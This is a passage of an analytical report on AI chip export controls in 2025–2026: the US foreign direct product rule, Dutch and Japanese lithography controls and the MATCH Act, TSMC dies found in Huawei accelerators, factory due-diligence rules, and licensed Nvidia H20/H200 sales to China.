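The Gulf states gained most from the change. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had been in the middle tier, with the same basic allocation as Poland. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Even at the older B200's rating, 35,000 chips total 1.26 billion TPP, about 60% more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a whole country.

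Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the licences for Nvidia and another American chipmaker, Cerebras, also required the two Gulf countries to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home. The Diffusion Rule's conditions concerned security, and a country could not improve its position under the rule by investing in the United States.

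The EU reached a much looser understanding. In a joint trade statement of 21 August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would then try to make the exports easier. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $40 billion would buy a million accelerators. A million B200s have a combined TPP of 36 billion, nearly three times what the 17 members with caps could have imported under their basic allocations.

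The statement does not oblige anyone to buy chips. The Commission can fund some public computing centres, but private companies make most of the purchases, and they would have bought American accelerators anyway because there was no European alternative. Countries such as Poland and Portugal benefited more from the United States dealing with the EU as one buyer, with one set of security requirements to negotiate.

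In late February 2026 the Commerce Department tried again to introduce worldwide licensing, sending other agencies a draft rule that tied the conditions to the size of a project instead of the country. Exporters would have received quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300s. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their use and admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have needed assurances from its government and an investment in American AI infrastructure, on the model of the Gulf licences.

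With matching investments, a European company with a fixed amount of capital could have built only half as much at home. Tom's Hardware calculated that they would in effect double the cost for buyers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, but this overstates the cost, since the investor would own a share of whatever it paid for in America. The department withdrew the draft in March, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

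The rule of November 2026 did not revive national quotas. None of the five countries it added to the licensing list is in the EU, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) shows. The older licence requirement, which covers about 40 countries, does not apply to EU members either, because BIS exempts its two groups of close partners, which together include all 27. A data-centre company in Lisbon can therefore buy as many H100s or B200s as one in Paris, without a licence or a cap. The controls on Chinese-owned buyers and on renting to Chinese companies apply in both cities. BIS also now has a procedure for adding further destinations to the list.

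## Getting other supplier countries and chip factories to comply

In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China. Tokyo Electron of Japan made comparable tools and could still sell them. American companies would have lost customers to it, with little harm to the Chinese factories. The United States had no lithography sales to block, because the leading makers, ASML and Nikon, are Dutch and Japanese.

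The United States can persuade other supplier countries to adopt the same limits, as CoCom's members did, or apply its own law to what foreign companies make and sell abroad. Under an agreement, each partner's licensing officers and customs enforce the controls, but the partners bargain over what the controls cover. Applying US law abroad doesn't require their consent, but it works only on companies that depend on American technology or customers. Washington has generally sought agreement while preparing to use its own law.

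### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

US export law covers goods made in the United States and foreign goods with enough American content. The usual threshold is 25% of the product, or 10% for sanctioned countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may have no American content, but the foreign direct product rule can still cover it because of how the factory made it.

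Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 and orders it from TSMC.

TSMC first has to determine whether the chip is a "direct product" of American technology or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the term means something produced directly by using either one. A chip also qualifies if the factory that makes it, or an essential piece of the factory's equipment, is itself a direct product. TSMC uses American machines to deposit and etch layers on the wafer, so the accelerator meets this test even if its designers used no American software.

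The chip's TPP of 5,000 is above the 4,800 threshold, so it is a controlled accelerator. If it were below the threshold, TSMC would still have to check the customer, because separate versions of the rule restrict foreign-made chips for Huawei and certain other companies on the Entity List.

Because these chips are going to Shanghai, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to ship them from Taiwan, and officials would refuse it by default. Sending them to the designer's subsidiary in another country would not help, since its parent is Chinese. Building the chip into a foreign server does not remove it from US control either (The National Law Review, 2026).

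If TSMC shipped without a licence, BIS could fine it and restrict its access to American equipment and software. This threat is credible even though TSMC is based outside the US, because it has factories in Arizona and many of its largest customers are American. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei's own chip designs.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same approach to chipmaking machines. Its new rules cover foreign machines that contain even one American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. One rule covers a short list of advanced tools going anywhere in China. Another covers nearly all other controlled chipmaking tools, but only if they are for one of the specially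 marked companies on the Entity List, initially 16. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had introduced their own controls after long negotiations.

### ASML's machines and China, 2019–2024

EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by passing the light through water. A factory can print finer patterns on a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips.

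The Dutch government had licensed ASML to send its first EUV machine to China, but under heavy American pressure it let the licence lapse in 2019, and the machine never left. Chinese factories then turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running. Chinese engineers have used such machines to make Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

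After imposing its own controls in October 2022, the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their toolmakers, and both agreed in principle within months. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's most advanced DUV machines on 1 September. The Dutch rules did not name China, and the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said they would affect a "very limited" number of companies and models. According to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*, the United States was meanwhile preparing to stop foreign equipment with even a small share of American parts from reaching about six Chinese factories.

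The first Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can still make 7-nanometre-class chips with repeated exposures. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over sales of these machines to advanced Chinese factories because of their American content. ASML then needed US permission to ship them from the Netherlands to those factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, so ASML applied to it instead.

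China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing its allies. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated" and that it was getting harder to argue they were about national security, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. He had sales to protect, and the Ascend chips are evidence against his view. If older machines can make accelerators, there is a security reason to control them, even if the controls also have commercial motives.

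### Who decides in the EU

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation contains a common list of civilian goods that also have military uses. Exporters need a licence from their own national government to send anything on the list out of the EU. The European Commission cannot grant or refuse these licences, even though the EU is generally responsible for trade policy.

The entries for chips and computers come mainly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of the EU, but not China or Taiwan. All members must agree to add an item to the list, so Russia can block a new entry aimed at China or itself. European officials have complained since the invasion of Ukraine that blocked proposals are leaving the list out of date.

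The list already covered EUV when the Dutch government stopped the 2019 sale. It applies to lithography machines that use light shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Members calculate the feature size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how widely it gathers light. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometres. They therefore fell just outside the limit, although repeated exposures let them print much finer patterns than that.

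In 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of some lithography machines under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control goods not on the EU list for reasons of public security. This worked because ASML is the only company in the EU that makes such machines. A national list is weaker when companies in several member states sell similar goods, since a Chinese buyer refused in one country can try another, and member states may enforce each other's lists but do not have to.

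The Commission closed some of these gaps in September 2025, when it added chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and quantum technology to the common list. It used controls that EU governments had already agreed to among themselves and with their partners, without waiting for Wassenaar to adopt them. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions, so two governments can decide differently on the same machine for the same customer, and the United States has to ask each one separately for identical treatment.

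### Servicing, sales and the MATCH Act

American and allied controls still differ most over machines already in China. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. China has hundreds of machines installed, so a ban on new sales alone would leave much of its existing capacity unaffected.

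Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make U.S. allies match American limits. The bill originally named five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and banned cryogenic etching and immersion lithography tools for all of China. *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the sponsors later dropped the ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on immersion lithography.

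The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The substitute text before it, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the following steps:

- Within 90 days of enactment, US agencies identify "chokepoint" equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot match, and the factories that make advanced chips there.
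- They negotiate with the supplier countries for equivalent controls, including licences for servicing.
- After 240 days, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has complied or list those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- For countries on that second list, Commerce imposes US controls on their equipment and on its servicing.

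Commerce could extend its controls to foreign chipmaking machines by covering any machine that contains American content, however little, or by restricting what buyers of American components may do with them. This threat is practical because ASML gets the light sources for its DUV machines from its own subsidiary in San Diego. Commerce could lift the controls once a country adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own.

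The Senate version allows 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The House text would expire after five years, so its controls would be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as almost immutable because a president could no longer relax them alone.

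ASML has a lot of money at stake in China. Zhang puts the country's share of ASML's net sales at 29.1% in 2025 and an expected 20% or so in 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33% for 2025, probably because it counts only machine sales, not servicing. Although China's share is falling, the value of its purchases should hardly change because ASML's total sales are growing quickly. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (2026) reports total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and a company forecast of €44–45 billion for 2026. On those figures, Chinese customers spent about €9.5 billion in 2025 and would spend about €9 billion in 2026. IO+ gives $1–1.5 billion as the usual estimate of what a servicing ban would cost ASML, and up to $9 billion for losing the Chinese market altogether.

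ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. Fouquet agrees but thinks a Chinese rival is still a long way off. If he is right, a ban could hold back Chinese chipmaking for years before a domestic machine replaced ASML's. A stronger objection is that a servicing ban would push Chinese engineers to try to repair, modify and copy the machines they already have, and they might learn how. The absence of American toolmakers since 2022 is weak evidence of how well the engineers would cope with such a ban, because ASML and Tokyo Electron have kept working in the same factories.

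John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out in any case. He may be right about China's intentions, but a ban could either shorten or lengthen the time China needs to do this.

The Dutch government rejects the bill mainly on grounds of sovereignty. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If Congress passed the bill, he said, the Dutch would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. ASML could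 also breach Chinese law by complying, because decrees Beijing adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

In late November the bill's sponsors expected to attach it to the annual defence bill. Its supporters can fairly say that three years of negotiation since the 2023 arrangement have not ended servicing by allied companies. But the United States still relies on Dutch officials to find out what ASML ships and where its engineers go, and the Dutch government may be slower to help if it has just lost a fight over sovereignty.

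### TSMC's chips in Huawei's accelerators

Chips made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, reached Huawei even though TSMC had cut Huawei off in 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's accelerators, and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, stopped supplying it and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, a step that required officials to find a risk to US interests but not to prove a crime in court.

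CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched the design. Neither figure comes from a published count of shipments.

Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package, so 2 million dies could make at most a million accelerators. With a TPP of about 12,500 each, they would match the arithmetic performance of roughly 790,000 H100s, nearly 16 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The real total must be lower, because some dies fail during packaging and Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory for each accelerator, but even half that total would be a very large breach.

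If the dies were for Huawei, the foreign direct product rule already barred TSMC from supplying them without a licence, and the rule failed because TSMC either did not know who the real customer was or did not look hard enough. A factory has the design files, but BIS found that contracts can prevent it from analysing them and that it is difficult to work out a chip's performance from them. The customer could also have another company package the die with memory after it left the factory's control.

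In October 2023, BIS told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits, and factories had no comparable guidance for those.

### Checks on factories and designers

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, BIS changed what a factory must assume about an order. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories and packaging companies must presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre accelerator. That includes many phone and laptop processors. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

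- The designer is on a list of approved companies or meets the conditions for an "authorised" designer.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

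BIS chose transistor count because factories can estimate it without the customer's help. They multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit on a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a die of 333 mm² reaches 30 billion. Two 200 mm² dies in one package would total 36 billion and fail the test, although each would pass alone. This measure is much cruder than TPP, but a dishonest customer cannot change it by falsifying a data sheet.

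The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and the list of approved packaging companies had 24. An authorised designer needs less vetting than an approved one. Its headquarters must be in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups of US partners, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the factory information about itself and its orders, and the factory reports this to BIS every quarter, along with the quantities sold. Factories must fill in a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying.

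Companies from China cannot join either list. A shell company in Europe with hidden Chinese owners might still pass as an authorised designer, since designers supply much of the information themselves. The quarterly reports give officials a chance to notice an unfamiliar company ordering hundreds of thousands of large chips, a chance they apparently did not have in the Sophgo case.

BIS tightened the system in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. A factory can no longer rely on a transistor count, whether its own or a packaging company's, if the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a country to which sending advanced accelerators already required a licence, or in one of five newly added countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised. BIS also now requires a licence to send a controlled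 accelerator to any country if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

Israel has many chip designers with no connection to Huawei, but Israeli companies cannot become authorised because the country is outside the two partner groups. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

Authorised status is also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to limit it from April 2026 but moved the deadline for applications to 31 December (BIS, 2026). After that date, a designer that has applied for approval may remain authorised for 180 days. From mid-2027, most companies that want TSMC to make a large processor may therefore need to pass a US government review first.

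## Conditional sales to China: Washington, Nvidia and Beijing

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip with reduced performance made for China. By August it was granting licences in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 for a larger share. The Chinese government then held up most of the sales that Washington had allowed. US officials licensed nearly 880,000 accelerators for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, but only a small fraction seem to have reached mainland China by the time Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

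### The H20 and the 15% payment

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips in China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% the same week, so the decision also put pressure on Beijing in a trade war. Nvidia had few other customers for the H20. It had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supply contracts.

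Nvidia had little legal leverage, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. The company also announced plans to produce as much as $500 billion worth of AI hardware in the United States over four years.

Beijing had stronger leverage in rare earths. On 4 April it had begun requiring export licences for seven of them and the magnets made from them, and by June some American and European carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made the H20 part of its deal with China on magnets. He also gave a commercial reason, which was to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while withholding the best chips.

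The Commerce Department issued no licences for several weeks. Huang met Trump in early August, and the first licences came within days. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia and AMD, which had its own reduced chip for China, had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated a lower share. Nvidia had already written off its chips, so it was easy for the company to accept 85% of the revenue. The government had more difficulty justifying the deal, because the payment did not make the chips less useful in a supercomputer.

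Nvidia told investors later that month that U.S. officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. Chinese customers had largely stopped ordering, partly because their government had told them to.

### The H200 and the terms of January 2026

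Nvidia now had permission to sell a chip that China would not accept, and Huang pressed for a better one. The company had at one point asked to sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump refused, but on 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers if the United States received 25%. He mentioned no Chinese concession in exchange. The clearest gains went to Nvidia and the US Treasury, though a better chip may also have helped preserve the trade truce that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed in October.

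Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the formal terms, which followed in January. The exporter had to show that its Chinese sales would not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer needed compliance procedures, including customer screening.

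The volume limit was loose. To ship every chip that officials had licensed by May, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to send about 1.76 million chips to American customers, which is plausible in a market of that size. The buyer's compliance procedures are the weakest condition, because they depend on a Chinese company to enforce a rule that its own government opposes.

US officials approved sales to a wide range of buyers. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and received approval for about 879,000. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list does not itself forbid exports, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after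 the Commerce Department had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the department had conducted any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The figures show that officials refused, delayed or reduced about three-quarters of what companies asked for, but not on what grounds.

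### Can the government charge for a licence?

The US Constitution forbids any "tax or duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value. The government called the charge a fee for using the harbour, but the court held that it was a tax because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue looks even harder to defend as a fee, since a licence for a billion dollars' worth of chips does not cost the government a thousand times as much to process as a licence for a million.

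The government had two possible replies. It could argue that Nvidia had agreed to pay for permission the government was free to refuse. This is doubtful, because officials generally cannot make permission depend on giving up a constitutional protection. It could also argue that the H20 was not an export from any state, since TSMC made it in Taiwan and Nvidia could ship it to China without bringing it to America. That argument is better, though odd, because the government was also claiming authority over the same chip under its export laws.

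The payment may also conflict with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The ban applies wherever the chip was made. Officials could argue that they were charging for the sales and not for the application, but Nvidia needed the licence to make the sales, and Trump had described the payment as his price for approving it.

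Few people were well placed to challenge any of this in court. Nvidia and AMD could have sued for a refund, but the government they sued would also have decided on their next licences. Anyone else would have struggled to prove that the payment had harmed them.

For the H200 the administration used an import tariff instead. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips, with an exemption for chips used in American data centres. He did so under a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The testing condition made H200s subject to the tariff by requiring chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States, where customs could collect the duty, before going on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route as a way for the government to collect its 25%.

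This version is easier to defend, because the Constitution allows import duties and the 2018 act does not mention them. But it weakens the argument about Taiwan, since the chips now leave from a US state. A challenger could argue that a duty on chips bound for China, with an exemption for chips that stay, is in effect an export tax. Under customs law, importers can also normally get most of a duty refunded when the goods leave again, so the tariff would raise little money unless the government withholds the refund.

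### Beijing's limits on purchases

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, two weeks after the company announced that it planned to resume H20 sales in China, and told it to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. But the proposals gave buyers of American chips reason to ask what later models might transmit.

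In August Chinese officials extended the pressure to Nvidia's customers, discouraging them from buying H20s, especially for government work. In September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law over an earlier acquisition. The same month, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another reduced-performance chip for China. Customs officers stepped up inspections of chip shipments that autumn. Reuters reported that Beijing also required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones already installed.

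Beijing treated the H200 similarly at first. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had instructions not to let it in. But by July Beijing had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, though it wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information reported these July details, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* summarises them.

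The policy makes sense if the aim is to protect domestic chipmakers without crippling the companies that depend on them. Chinese chips handle inference more easily than training, so reserving inference for Huawei and others gives them a large market. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, and Beijing let in some American chips for it. Security may also have been a genuine concern, but it does not explain why officials would allow a suspect chip for training a company's most valuable models while discouraging its use for running them.

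### What the companies wanted

China's technology companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than their government would let them import. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall below the American export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no one could legally export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

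Those prices suggest that many buyers did not regard Chinese chips as an adequate substitute. Their engineers have built their systems on Nvidia's software, and moving a large model to another chip takes months. A company gains most by buying the best chip available and letting its rivals work with Huawei's. But Huawei's chips and software will improve slowly if no demanding customer uses them. The Chinese government can solve this problem for the chipmakers by limiting every company's imports at once, which leaves the technology companies with weaker models and higher costs.

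Chinese buyers did not openly oppose the policy. Companies such as Alibaba need the government's goodwill for much more than chips. Some buyers turned to intermediaries instead, and three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China by indirect routes.

### Minerals as a counterweight

China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

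In October 2025, Beijing issued a counterpart to Washington's foreign direct product rule, claiming authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

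The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the understanding behind the truce, under which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and Beijing would keep critical minerals flowing. US officials have complained repeatedly that shipments are too small and too slow. HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* cites a CSIS estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before the controls. Beijing thus kept much of its leverage during the truce, because licensing officers can slow shipments without announcing anything.

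If either country cut off supply completely, it would do the most damage in the short run but also give the other the strongest reason to build its own supply. New mines, refineries and chip factories all take years to build. China's mineral controls have still made every American chip decision harder since April 2025, and Lutnick's account of the H20 reversal suggests that Beijing had already used them to win at least one concession.

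### How many chips arrived

A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, when the licensing records end (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 14 July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that shipments had begun but were "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

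ByteDance and Tencent then took deliveries, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. CNA, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 were waiting there in November. At 700 watts each, they would draw 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. Several large internet companies had each managed to bring about 10,000 into the mainland.

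Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. In the quarter to 25 October, the company reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is at most 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. Both sources put the number of H200s that reached the mainland in the tens of thousands.

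On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for diverting chips. BIS had also just tightened its rules, and Nvidia was giving up much less revenue than its licences implied because Beijing was still refusing large imports. The board brought Huang back on 23 November after Trump lobbied it.

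### Dependence or supply

Huang argues that China will develop AI in any event and that America is better off if China uses American hardware. In his view, Chinese programmers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing for Nvidia's software, leaving Huawei with fewer customers, less money and less feedback to improve its own software. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research, and Washington can still cut China off later. Huang told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Kessler made a similar argument for selling the H200, saying this would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

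His opponents say the sales give a rival the hardware it finds hardest to make. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The White House's technology adviser defended the policy to Congress the same week. In a letter published by Meeks's office, the Democratic legislators Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren argued that approving H200 sales conflicted with the 2018 export control act, which makes it American policy to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications".

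Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025. Counted as one H100 each, the chips licensed by May would have added nearly 90% to that stock. If Huawei had still sold as many of its own chips as it would have otherwise, almost all of the added computing power would have been a net gain for China.

The main disagreement is over whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them, which evidence should be able to settle. If Chinese factories are already making as many accelerators as they can and selling them all, an H200 adds to the total, and refusing it leaves China with less computing power. If Huawei has spare capacity and unsold stock, an H200 may take a sale from it. Useful evidence would include Huawei's output and order backlog, the share of its suppliers' chips that work, and whether its customers change their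 Ascend orders after they receive H200s. Records of which chips Chinese developers use to train their main models would show whether access to Nvidia chips delays the switch away from Nvidia's software.

The evidence so far favours opponents of the sales in the short run. H200 prices in China tripled in a year, which suggests that local chips are scarce or clearly inferior. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of computing power while the H20 was restricted, but this is limited support for Huang's argument because a restriction can raise Huawei's market share while reducing the total supply. His argument holds only if the sales slow Huawei's later growth enough to outweigh the computing power that China gains immediately, and no one has shown that they do.

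Another problem for the dependence argument is that it requires Chinese companies to choose their own chips, and Beijing limits what they buy. If the government lets in enough H200s for training and reserves inference for Huawei, China gets the chips it needs most and Huawei keeps its customers. Cutting China off later would also have less effect than it once would have, because Washington already did so in April 2025 and Beijing now plans for it to happen again. Still, Beijing would probably not limit its companies' purchases if it thought dependence was harmless.

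The claim about research money is weaker. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China, including Hong Kong, or 13% of its revenue, and spent $12.9 billion on research and development. It could have paid for all of that research without selling anything to China. While packaging and memory are scarce, making fewer chips for China also lets Nvidia make more to sell elsewhere. The 2025 write-down is a counterexample, but it involved chips that Nvidia had designed for a single market and already built.

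### Buyer priority and licence review

Congress has tried to write two limits into law. One, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 2025. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it. BIS then included a milder version in its January 2026 terms, through the conditions on American supply and volume.

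By the end of 2026 Huang had adopted the principle himself. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, submitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. When Banks asked him at the hearing why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect, Huang said he did not know the bill's details. The priority would cost Nvidia little while American companies buy nearly everything it can make, but it would matter if American demand fell and China became the best customer for the surplus.

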